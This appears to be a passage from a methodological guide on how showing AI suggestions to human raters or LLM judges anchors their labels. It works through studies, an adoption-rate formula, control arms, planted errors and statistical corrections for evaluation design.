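This change matters when testing the model, even though the workers' accuracy stayed about the same. More undercorrection and less overcorrection both increase the number of statements workers approve. If a study uses the approval rate as a measure of the model's accuracy, the model looks better just because objecting takes more work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another supply the correct values, so that nobody can save effort by approving.

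Half the workers began with three wrong statements and half with three right ones, but this made little difference to how they treated the later ones. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't clearly improve workers' performance either. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a more generous one might still work.

Workers caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule in the instructions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. One statement was right, but seeing why required knowing about two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

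Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 items right and all 20 mistakes come from misapplying a rule. Reviewers who catch 31% of the mistakes will correct about six and leave 14 in the answer key. If they make no other changes, the model will then score 94% against that key. Reviewing pre-annotations is a reasonable way to catch slips, but a poor way to discover that a model has misunderstood the task.

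Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without pre-annotations, so their experiment can't show that seeing the AI's answer made people worse at applying the rules. The rules may have been difficult anyway. Raters who start from scratch can also get a difficult rule wrong, but often in a different way from the model. Those disagreements give the researcher a reason to look at the items again.

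### Attitudes to AI

About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who viewed AI favourably approved more wrong statements and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct statements.

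These results don't yet show that evaluations should hire sceptics, because more than half of the scored statements were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to object. In a hypothetical case, sceptics approve 30% of wrong statements and reject 30% of right ones, while enthusiasts approve 45% of wrong ones and reject 20% of right ones. When four in seven statements are wrong, sceptics are right 70% of the time and enthusiasts 66%. When a better model gets only one in ten wrong, sceptics are still right 70% of the time but enthusiasts are right 77.5% of the time, so a panel of sceptics could underrate a good model.

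Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the half of respondents who viewed AI more favourably. If that is typical, an ordinary crowd sample will tend to accept what the model proposes. Beck and colleagues also worry about AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people and may miss errors when they check their own systems.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a related pattern in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with every answer marked right or wrong and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, though the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

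When the grade was too harsh (a 5), teachers' own grades were on average about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. The study's main estimate, from a regression, is that the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred to the AI most.

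These teachers responded to the AI label, while Schroeder and colleagues' annotators hardly did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A researcher therefore can't take an estimate of anchoring from one study and subtract it from the results of another.

### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

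Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling this behaviour a bias. The essay examines a 2022 study in which crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told them that an AI adviser was right 85% of the time and chose practice examples to match. In the main task of one experiment, it was right only about 60% of the time. Workers without the AI did better on the students it got wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring. Collins points out that workers with the AI did better on the students it got right, and that overall the groups performed about equally. If people have good reason to think an adviser is 85% accurate, they should usually follow it, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

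Collins thinks the more common problem is that people follow AI too little. In a 2018 experiment, participants who chose to use a statistical model's forecasts could adjust them, and their adjustments either made no difference or increased the error. A review of 106 studies found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

Collins is largely right about decisions, where the goal is for people to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the standard precise by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The appropriate level of reliance is how often that decision-maker would choose the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own.

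That level can be very high. Take the rater from the earlier example who labels comments as hateful or harmless and gets 80% right, and a model that gets 90% right, with unrelated mistakes. The model is right and the rater wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of comments, and the reverse is true of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the model is therefore right

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%

of the time. A rater who knows this, and has no other clue to which of them is right, should adopt the model's answer every time. Doing so raises the rater's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

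It would be sensible for raters to defer to a model they believe is accurate, but labels copied from a model can't test it. If raters had heard that a model was right 90% of the time when it was really right 60% of the time, they would have the same reason to copy its answers, and its perfect score would reflect only its reputation. Researchers who want to know how good a model is should therefore hide its answers from raters, although showing them may help a content moderation team make better decisions.

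Statistical corrections for human error don't solve this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes one for checking an LLM judge against fallible people. It requires that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. The method of working backwards from agreement to a model's accuracy needs the same condition. If raters who copy the model are 90% accurate and agree with it every time, the method gives

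(1 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.125

or an accuracy of 112.5%. An impossible result at least warns the researcher that something is wrong. When raters copy only some of the answers, the result can be too high and still look plausible.

Adding raters doesn't help much if they all see the same suggestion. Even judges that don't see one another's answers can share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten LLM judges shared so many errors that they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

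People can adopt a model's faults along with its strengths. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants showed little bias when they chose job candidates alone, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations around 90% of the time. Whether this was unreasonable depends on what they had reason to believe about the AI, but an audit comparing the AI's picks with the participants' final choices would have found close agreement and missed the bias.

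To tell whether people follow AI too much or too little, researchers need reference answers that don't share the AI's mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI's help. The X-rays and the labels used to train the AI came from the same public collection. Judged by that collection's labels, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images without seeing the existing labels or the AI's answers. This panel found 23 of the images too unclear to classify. By the panel's grades, the students' accuracy on the other 27 rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

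The panel's members often disagreed before they discussed the images, so their verdict isn't certain to be better than the original labels. But if the original labels and the AI share a mistake, a student who copies the AI gets credit for good judgement, and a student who correctly overrules it loses a point.

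## Testing a study for anchoring

Researchers who show raters a model's answers can measure how much those answers change the labels. They can randomly assign some raters to see no model answers (a control arm), then compare the two groups' labels to see how far the answers move raters towards the model. They can also plant wrong suggestions among the model's answers and count how often raters accept them.

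### Running a control arm

Suppose a team is labelling 2,000 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, with a model's label on the screen. To test for anchoring, the team draws 160 replies at random and randomly splits its raters into two groups. One group sees the model's labels and the other does not. Five raters from each group label each reply, and both groups get the same instructions, pay and number of questions. The team then calculates how often each group's labels match the model's. Apart from chance, any difference between the two rates comes from seeing the model's labels.

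The raters and the replies for the control arm both have to be drawn at random. If the control arm gets the most experienced raters, or the replies left over at the end, the groups will differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Letting raters decide whether to open the model's label would also be a mistake, because they would probably open it for the replies they found hardest.

Each rater could instead label some replies with the model's labels visible and some without, as the policy experts did in Choi and colleagues' study. A strict rater then affects both arms. But a rater who has seen 50 of the model's labels may learn, for example, how it treats swearing, and apply the same rule when its labels are hidden. If the same people have to do both, they should do the unassisted replies first.

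### The adoption rate

A rise in agreement from 60% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 95% look different, but the second removes a larger share of the disagreement. A simple model takes this into account. If unassisted raters agree with the model at rate A, they disagree with it in 1 − A of cases. Suppose that raters who see the model's answer adopt it in a share λ of those cases and change nothing else. Agreement in the assisted arm is then

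A′ = A + λ(1 − A)

and rearranging gives the adoption rate:

λ = (A′ − A) / (1 − A)

An adoption rate of 0 means the model's answers had no effect, and a rate of 1 means raters dropped every objection they would otherwise have had.

In Berzak and colleagues' grammar experiment, the Turbo parser matched 82.29% of the key that people made without it and 89.16% of the key that people made by correcting its output:

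λ = (89.16 − 82.29) / (100 − 82.29) = 0.39

The correctors accepted the parser's analysis in about 40% of cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. For the other parser, RBG, the rate was 32%. Berzak and colleagues report this rate as "error reduction", because each such acceptance removes an apparent error from the parser's score.

The students also corrected the programs' part-of-speech tags. Turbo's score on these tags rose only from 95.32% to 97.62%, but λ is 0.49 because there was little disagreement to begin with.

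The same formula gives a higher figure for Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers, whose chosen themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by at least 81% with them:

λ = (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.68

This figure is only a rough indication, because the overlap counts themes that at least three of five workers chose, and one worker's choice can change the majority. For the same set of choices, requiring four of the five workers to agree gives a λ of 0.42 to 0.54, depending on how the screen showed the suggestions, and requiring all five gives 0.22 to 0.33.

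A rough calculation converts the 0.68 into a rate for individual workers. If every theme were equally easy to spot and the five workers chose separately, a majority would pick 40% of GPT-4's themes when each worker picked about 45% of them, and 81% when each worker picked about 68%. The individual adoption rate would then be (0.68 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.42. Some themes were clearly easier to spot than others, so this estimate isn't reliable, but it suggests that Schroeder and colleagues' workers may have been about as easily influenced as Berzak and colleagues' students. The overlap also excludes themes that GPT-4 didn't suggest, so it can't show whether workers overlooked a theme because it wasn't on the list.

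### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that seeing the model's answer never drives raters away from it. But some raters may distrust AI enough to reject an answer they would have given themselves. Suppose that unassisted agreement is 70%, and that raters who see the model's answer adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would have disagreed and reject it in 5% of the cases where they would have agreed. Assisted agreement is then 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 75.5%, and the formula gives a λ of only 0.18. λ can therefore be low even when the model's answer influences raters considerably in both directions, especially when unassisted agreement is high.

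Raters probably also adopt some answers more readily than others. λ is an average over the items in the test, so it may not apply to harder items, another model or a redesigned screen.

The formula is for labels that either match or don't. For scores on a scale, researchers can divide the distance ratings moved towards the model's score by the original gap between them. The hypothetical pathologist who went from 20% to 30% after seeing an estimate of 40% moved half the gap.

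### How many judgements a test needs

A small control arm can easily miss anchoring. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of judgements in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates. To tell 60% from 70%, this is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 353

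These have to be independent judgements, but judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another, as do judgements of the same text. Researchers allow for this by multiplying n by a design effect. Beck and colleagues estimated theirs at 1.25 from earlier labels for the same kind of task, which would raise 353 to about 441.

The design effect can be much larger when several people judge each item. With five raters per reply and a correlation of 0.3 between their judgements, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and each arm needs about 777 judgements. The 160 replies in the example, with five judgements each, provide 800, which is probably more than enough because raters in both arms judge the same replies, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

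Measuring λ precisely takes more data than detecting it. With 353 independent judgements per arm and agreement rates of 60% and 70%, the estimate of λ is 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.40. Because the interval excludes zero but is wide, the team would know that the model's labels had influenced its raters, but not by how much. The control arm's agreement rate is the best estimate of unassisted agreement.

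### Planting wrong suggestions

The adoption rate doesn't show whether raters were right to change their answers. A researcher can measure how often they accept bad advice by attaching wrong suggestions to some items with known correct answers and counting the approvals. The known answers should come from experts who worked without the model. Some of the other items should have correct suggestions, so that raters who reject everything don't look careful.

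Beck and colleagues' emissions task was a test of this kind. Experts had already established the correct figures in two rounds of labelling, and the planted errors imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

A planted-error test also needs a control arm of workers who see no suggestions, which Beck and colleagues didn't have. Their workers approved 69% of the suggested values that broke a rule in the instructions. If workers without suggestions chose the wrong value 10% of the time, the adoption rate for these errors would be (0.69 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.66. If they chose it 50% of the time, the rate would be 0.38. A rate of 0.66 would be a reason to hide the suggestions, but at 0.38 there would be at least as much reason to rewrite the instructions, since workers would often make the error without seeing a suggestion.

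Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. In tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 acted as a judge, sorting marketing messages into three classes according to whether they followed the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 gave 65.8% of these the same wrong label without seeing it, and 81.5% when the prompt included it, so λ was 0.46. For another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked a wrong label at random. Including that label in the prompt raised agreement with it only from 11.4% to 18.7%, a λ of 0.08. The two sets contained different messages, and people may behave differently from GPT-4.1. Still, researchers who planted only random errors could easily conclude that their raters were hard to mislead.

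About 100 judgements of planted errors are enough for a rough check. If raters approve the error in 30% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, or somewhat more if a few raters supply most of the judgements. The researcher should scatter the planted errors thinly among ordinary suggestions, because a long run of obvious mistakes might make raters unusually suspicious. Afterwards the researcher has to remove these judgements from the final data and should tell the raters about the planted errors.

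Measuring working time can't replace planting errors as a test for anchoring. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught most of the simple errors, yet they spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones.

### Validating an LLM judge

Suppose that raters are checking an LLM judge that truly agrees with people 70% of the time, but they can see its verdicts and λ is 0.5. The measured agreement is

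0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85

A judge that people would overrule three times in ten now looks good enough to replace them.

*RobustMAD* (2026), a test of small models that inspect photographs of products for defects, used GPT-5 to score the models' answers. To validate the scores, five experts reviewed them for 370 randomly chosen questions. The experts saw the reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation, then entered "y" or "n" to show whether they agreed with the score. They agreed 93.8% of the time.

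The true agreement could be close to that or far below it. Rearranging the formula gives A = (A′ − λ) / (1 − λ). If λ was 0.39, as it was for the Turbo parser, the experts would have agreed with GPT-5 on about 90% of the questions without seeing its scores. If λ was 0.8, they would have agreed on about 69%. The study had no control arm, so we can't tell which figure is closer. An expert who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 might also accept a 4 as reasonable, so "agree" is an easier standard than giving the same score. Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing, because experts had to give a reason for it.

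*RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring would minimise anchoring, but rejects it out of a reasonable concern that giving five related scores per answer would have tired the experts. A less tiring compromise would have been to ask for only the overall score on about 100 of the questions, without showing GPT-5's. The researchers kept the five experts separate from the 12 people who had checked the reference answers. This prevented anyone from reviewing scores based on their own reference answers, but it did not reduce the risk of the experts anchoring on the GPT-5 scores they were shown.

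In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored a sample of work using the same criteria as the LLM judge. They couldn't see the judge's scores, which model had helped produce the work, or which experimental group its author had been in. The researchers could then compare how closely the judge agreed with the raters and how closely the raters agreed with one another.

### Correcting a judge's average with human labels

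Researchers can also use human labels to correct an LLM judge's average score. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which combines a judge's labels for a large set of outputs with human labels for a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one, and the researcher subtracts that difference:

estimate = judge's average on the large set − (judge's average on the sample − human average on the sample)

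Suppose an LLM judge calls 80% of 10,000 outputs acceptable. On a random sample of 500 others, it also accepts 80%, but people accept 65%. Subtracting this 15-point gap from the judge's 80% on the 10,000 outputs gives an estimate of 65%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are the truth the researcher wants to measure.

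The proof no longer protects the result if raters saw the judge's labels. When a rater and the judge would have agreed, seeing the label changes nothing. When they would have disagreed, the rater takes the judge's label with probability λ. If raters are equally likely to give way in both directions, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and the reverse, their average becomes

human average + λ × (judge's average − human average)

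With a λ of 0.6, this is 65 + 0.6 × 15 = 74%. In the sample, the judge's average now appears only six points too high, so the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%. In general, the bias is λ(judge's average − human average), which is nine points here.

The margin of error also becomes misleadingly small. Its size depends mainly on how often the judge and the raters disagree. Suppose that unassisted raters disagree with the judge on 25% of outputs. Anchoring would reduce this to 10%, with the following results:

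| | Raters work unassisted | Raters see the judge's labels (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Human average on the sample | 65% | 74% |
| Correction to the judge's 80% | −15 points | −6 points |
| Estimate | 65% | 74% |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±4.3 points | ±2.8 points |

The anchored estimate of 74% is nine points too high but looks more precise. Collecting more labels the same way would only narrow its margin of error.

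Other versions of the correction have the same problem. Chen and colleagues also study one that adjusts how heavily the estimate relies on the judge, and an older method that uses the judge's error rates. With a large sample, both settle on the average of whatever human labels the researcher supplies. (Papers on the first of these methods also use λ for the weight on the judge, which has nothing to do with the adoption rate.)

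Anchoring in a pilot can also lead a team to plan for too few human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, which is smaller when the judge predicts those labels well. In the example, a team that wants a margin of four points needs about 570 human labels. If its pilot raters had seen the judge's labels, the team would calculate that it needed only about 240.

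The methods in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) and *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) combine several imperfect labels, but they too need labels with unrelated errors, which researchers won't get if every rater sees the same suggestion.

### LLM judges that see earlier scores

An LLM judge may also see another judge's verdict before giving its own. This often happens when a program revises a text several times and keeps the earlier scores in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

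Each model judged every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision, and the third also included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the prompt presented it as real. The researchers used four randomness settings and made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and setting. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced usable scores.

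Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. The share of texts that Claude accepted fell by 22 percentage points, so an irrelevant number could cause many good texts to be sent back for another revision. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for the other kinds of text.

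The size of the earlier score sometimes mattered little. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.0 with no earlier score and about 4.4 with an earlier score of either 1.0 or 3.9. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, by contrast, a higher number on the wheel led to higher estimates. GPT-4.1 may have treated any score below 4 as a sign that the text had already failed. The attempt number could also have contributed, because the third condition always included it. The study had no high earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether they would raise a judge's ratings.

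Telling the GPT-4.1 judge to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested two instructions on one summary: this one and another that told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring.

| Extra instruction | Average with no earlier score | Average with an earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
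| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning stopped the size of the earlier score from mattering, but the overall drop was as large as before. A researcher who compared only high and low earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked. Its failure shows up in the comparison with the control condition, which had no earlier score.

The warning worked better on the marketing messages. Without the warning, randomly chosen wrong labels reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. One summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to predict when a warning will help, so leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer.

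Seeing an earlier score can make a judge more accurate if that score is right. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had three open models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the human reviewers' average grade, rounded to a whole number, the largest model's agreement with that grade rose from 64% to 84%. But the prompt contained the correct answer, so the increase isn't evidence that the model judged research better.

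Preiss and Yang also gave the models each possible grade in turn, and the final grade matched the supplied one in 31.9% of cases. They reasonably take this as evidence that the models weren't simply copying. A model that ignored the supplied grades would still match them 25% of the time, because one of the four would always be the grade it would have given anyway. The adoption rate is therefore (0.319 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.09. For the largest model, when given the correct grades, it is 0.57. The 0.09 figure pools several models, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits the results for the marketing messages, where plausible labels had more influence than random ones.

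Some judges have to see a verdict because their task is to check it. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied judges that check a program's decisions about whether two database records match. In one case, the program correctly decided that a record for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* didn't match a record for the whole film series. The judge gave this decision 3 out of 10, apparently because the two records had the same name and director.

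When the researchers reversed the program's decision and nothing else, the judges' scores changed by more than two points in 53–99% of cases. That alone doesn't prove anchoring, because a good judge should give opposite scores to opposite decisions. Better evidence is how well the judges told right decisions from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a correct decision gets a higher score than an incorrect one. This chance is 0.5 for a judge that guesses, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 when the judges could see the program's decision.

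The researchers then hid the decision and asked the same models whether the records matched. On the same measure, the models scored 0.98–1.00 for one program's matches between records with distinctive names, and 0.93–0.95 for medical terms. This was an easier task, since most of the non-matching pairs were random and probably obvious. Even so, it suggests that a judge can avoid the problem simply by answering the question without seeing the program's decision. Ordinary software can then check whether the two answers agree. Human raters can work the same way.

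## Giving raters AI help without giving them the verdict

Hiding a model's answers keeps raters' judgements independent, but some work is too hard for people to do well alone. Someone checking a 40-page report on heart drugs may skim the second half, and a non-specialist might overlook a wrong dose. An AI system could find the relevant sources and passages without telling the rater whether the report is right. Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how many errors raters miss without it and how much it biases them towards the AI's conclusion.

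### What unaided raters miss

Ordinary raters can miss most of the errors in a translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the errors that highly skilled translators found with those that raters had marked in a WMT campaign. The WMT raters had marked only 21% of the errors the skilled translators found, while the skilled translators found 90% of those the WMT raters had marked. Another group of raters, using the same error-span method, marked 52% of the skilled translators' findings. Two automatic systems marked 33–44%, so a machine could probably have pointed the WMT raters to errors they overlooked, but it would have helped the stronger group less.

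Machine marks are a poor substitute for human ones, though. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems in WMT's 2025 competition had F1 scores of 9–13%, compared with 47% for human raters.

A second reading without AI also catches some missed errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review errors they had marked earlier, without telling them whose marks they were. The translators deleted about a tenth of their old marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-to-English translations and 41% for English-to-German. Their revised marks also agreed better with other translators' marks. However, researchers have to pay for the second reading.

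AI help is most worth considering when outputs are long, when checking them takes specialist knowledge, or when a pilot shows that raters miss many errors. A specialist can review 50 outputs before the main study to see how many errors raters miss. If unaided raters already catch nearly everything, AI help adds a risk of anchoring for little benefit. It is also of little use for questions of taste, such as whether a rater enjoyed a story, because raters don't need search results to answer them.

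### Sending low-confidence cases to people

One way to use AI is to let it handle the easy cases and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference answer.

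The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 24 of 30 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", for example, the confidence was 80%.

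Next, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked the sentences without AI help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix.

But people did better on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone was

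280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 = 1.6 percentage points

Finally, the researchers showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Both gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured its result on the same sentences, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The run that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had taken part in earlier experiments, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

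The remaining errors also matter for evaluation. From these figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, which leaves about 125 wrong verdicts that no rater saw. They make up roughly three-quarters of all the errors in the final labels. If someone graded the AI fact-checker against those labels, it would automatically score 100% on the 1,638 sentences. On the other 280, it would match the assisted raters about 57% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Its total score would be

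(1,638 + 0.57 × 280) / 1,918 = 94%

although its real accuracy is 87.7%. Labels made this way can still be good training data, but as a test they will also flatter any other model that shares the AI's confident mistakes.

Auditing a random sample of the high-confidence cases shows how common errors are among them. With a sample of 200 of the 1,638 sentences, the margin of error on an 8% error rate would be about four percentage points. The auditors should be specialists who can't see the AI's answers, since the ordinary raters in this study were less accurate than the AI.

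### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments to find out which kind of help works best. Each had about 72 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences. The approximate figures are back-calculated from the overall averages and the reported statistics.

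| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed cases | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Seeing everything helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so the overall benefit was small. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained eight points when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

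The adoption rate makes the difference clearer. With only two possible answers, a rater who is wrong when the AI is right must have disagreed with it. Raters who saw everything gave up that disagreement in about half of such cases:

(0.86 − 0.713) / (1 − 0.713) = 0.51

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict gave up a correct answer in about 27% of cases ((0.615 − 0.45) / 0.615). Raters who saw quotations without a verdict followed the AI less often. They corrected a wrong answer in 28% of cases when the AI was right, and never gave up a correct answer when it was wrong.

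This result supports showing raters evidence alone, but one experiment with about 70 people per group isn't conclusive. Evidence alone was clearly better than no help, two opposing arguments, or a verdict with a confidence score. Its lead over the full output could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues also point out that the AI may have found good sources but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The quotations would then have been useful even when the verdict was wrong. If the quotations had been misleading, raters might have done worse. A set of quotations that all support one answer comes close to being a verdict, and raters can't easily tell what the AI left out.

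Showing a confidence score didn't protect raters from bad verdicts. When raters saw a verdict and its score without evidence or reasoning, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, even though the scores for those sentences were low. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse on those sentences, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. With this bonus, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

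Every form of help made raters slower. Search results alone took the most time, probably because raters had to read through them to find anything useful. Researchers who adopt this kind of help should therefore expect it to improve the labels but not to lower their cost.

### When raters gain experience

The benefit of evidence disappeared in later experiments. Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters again, who had by then practised on this and other fact-checking tasks. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

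On the 280 low-confidence sentences, these practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without help. Search results and quotations made no clear difference. The full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced their accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. The same output without confidence scores made no significant difference.

Sending low-confidence sentences to people still worked. Combining the AI's confident answers with the majority vote of unaided raters gave 90.3%, and using raters who saw evidence instead gave 90.5%. The difference is small, so the earlier 91.3% is better read as a result for one group of raters at one time than as a general benefit of showing evidence.

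Experienced raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations add little. Whatever the reason, a pilot that shows a benefit for new raters isn't enough to justify using the same help for a year. Researchers can keep a small control group without AI help and compare the two groups every few months. They should also run a new comparison when they switch to a better AI, because the help's errors and usefulness will change.

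### Marking translation errors in advance

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters somewhat more than evidence by having GPT-4 mark suspected translation errors as minor or major. Raters could remove, change or add marks. They then scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing a score from the AI.

The researchers hired 21 professional translators to evaluate 13 sets of English-to-German translations, including one set produced by people. They compared the results with ratings from people who had marked errors without help. The table shows agreement as a correlation.

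| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between raters' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement with the rater's own earlier scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment, so most of the extra errors came from GPT-4. They may have been real, because unaided raters can miss most of a translation's errors, as the WMT raters in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* did. The assisted scores also correlated more strongly with WMT's expert ratings than the unaided scores did. This is better evidence of quality than agreement between assisted raters, because the experts hadn't started from GPT-4's marks.

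Assisted raters may have agreed more partly because they saw the same marks before scoring. Zouhar and colleagues argue that the higher agreement isn't the result of automation bias, because the raters set the final scores themselves. But the researchers also suggest that the marks lowered scores by drawing attention to a translation's faults.

To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers planted errors that GPT-4's marks didn't cover. For example, they changed the end of "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "squirrels are never". Raters saw both the original and the garbled version among their other work.

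| Result of the check | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the garbled passage | 56% | 71% |
| Rater marked more errors in the garbled version | 54% | 61% |
| Rater gave the garbled version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

The average pass rate was 65% without AI marks and 69% with them. But while raters with AI marks were better at pointing to the planted error, they were less consistent in giving the worse translation a lower score, which is the check that matters most for ranking systems.

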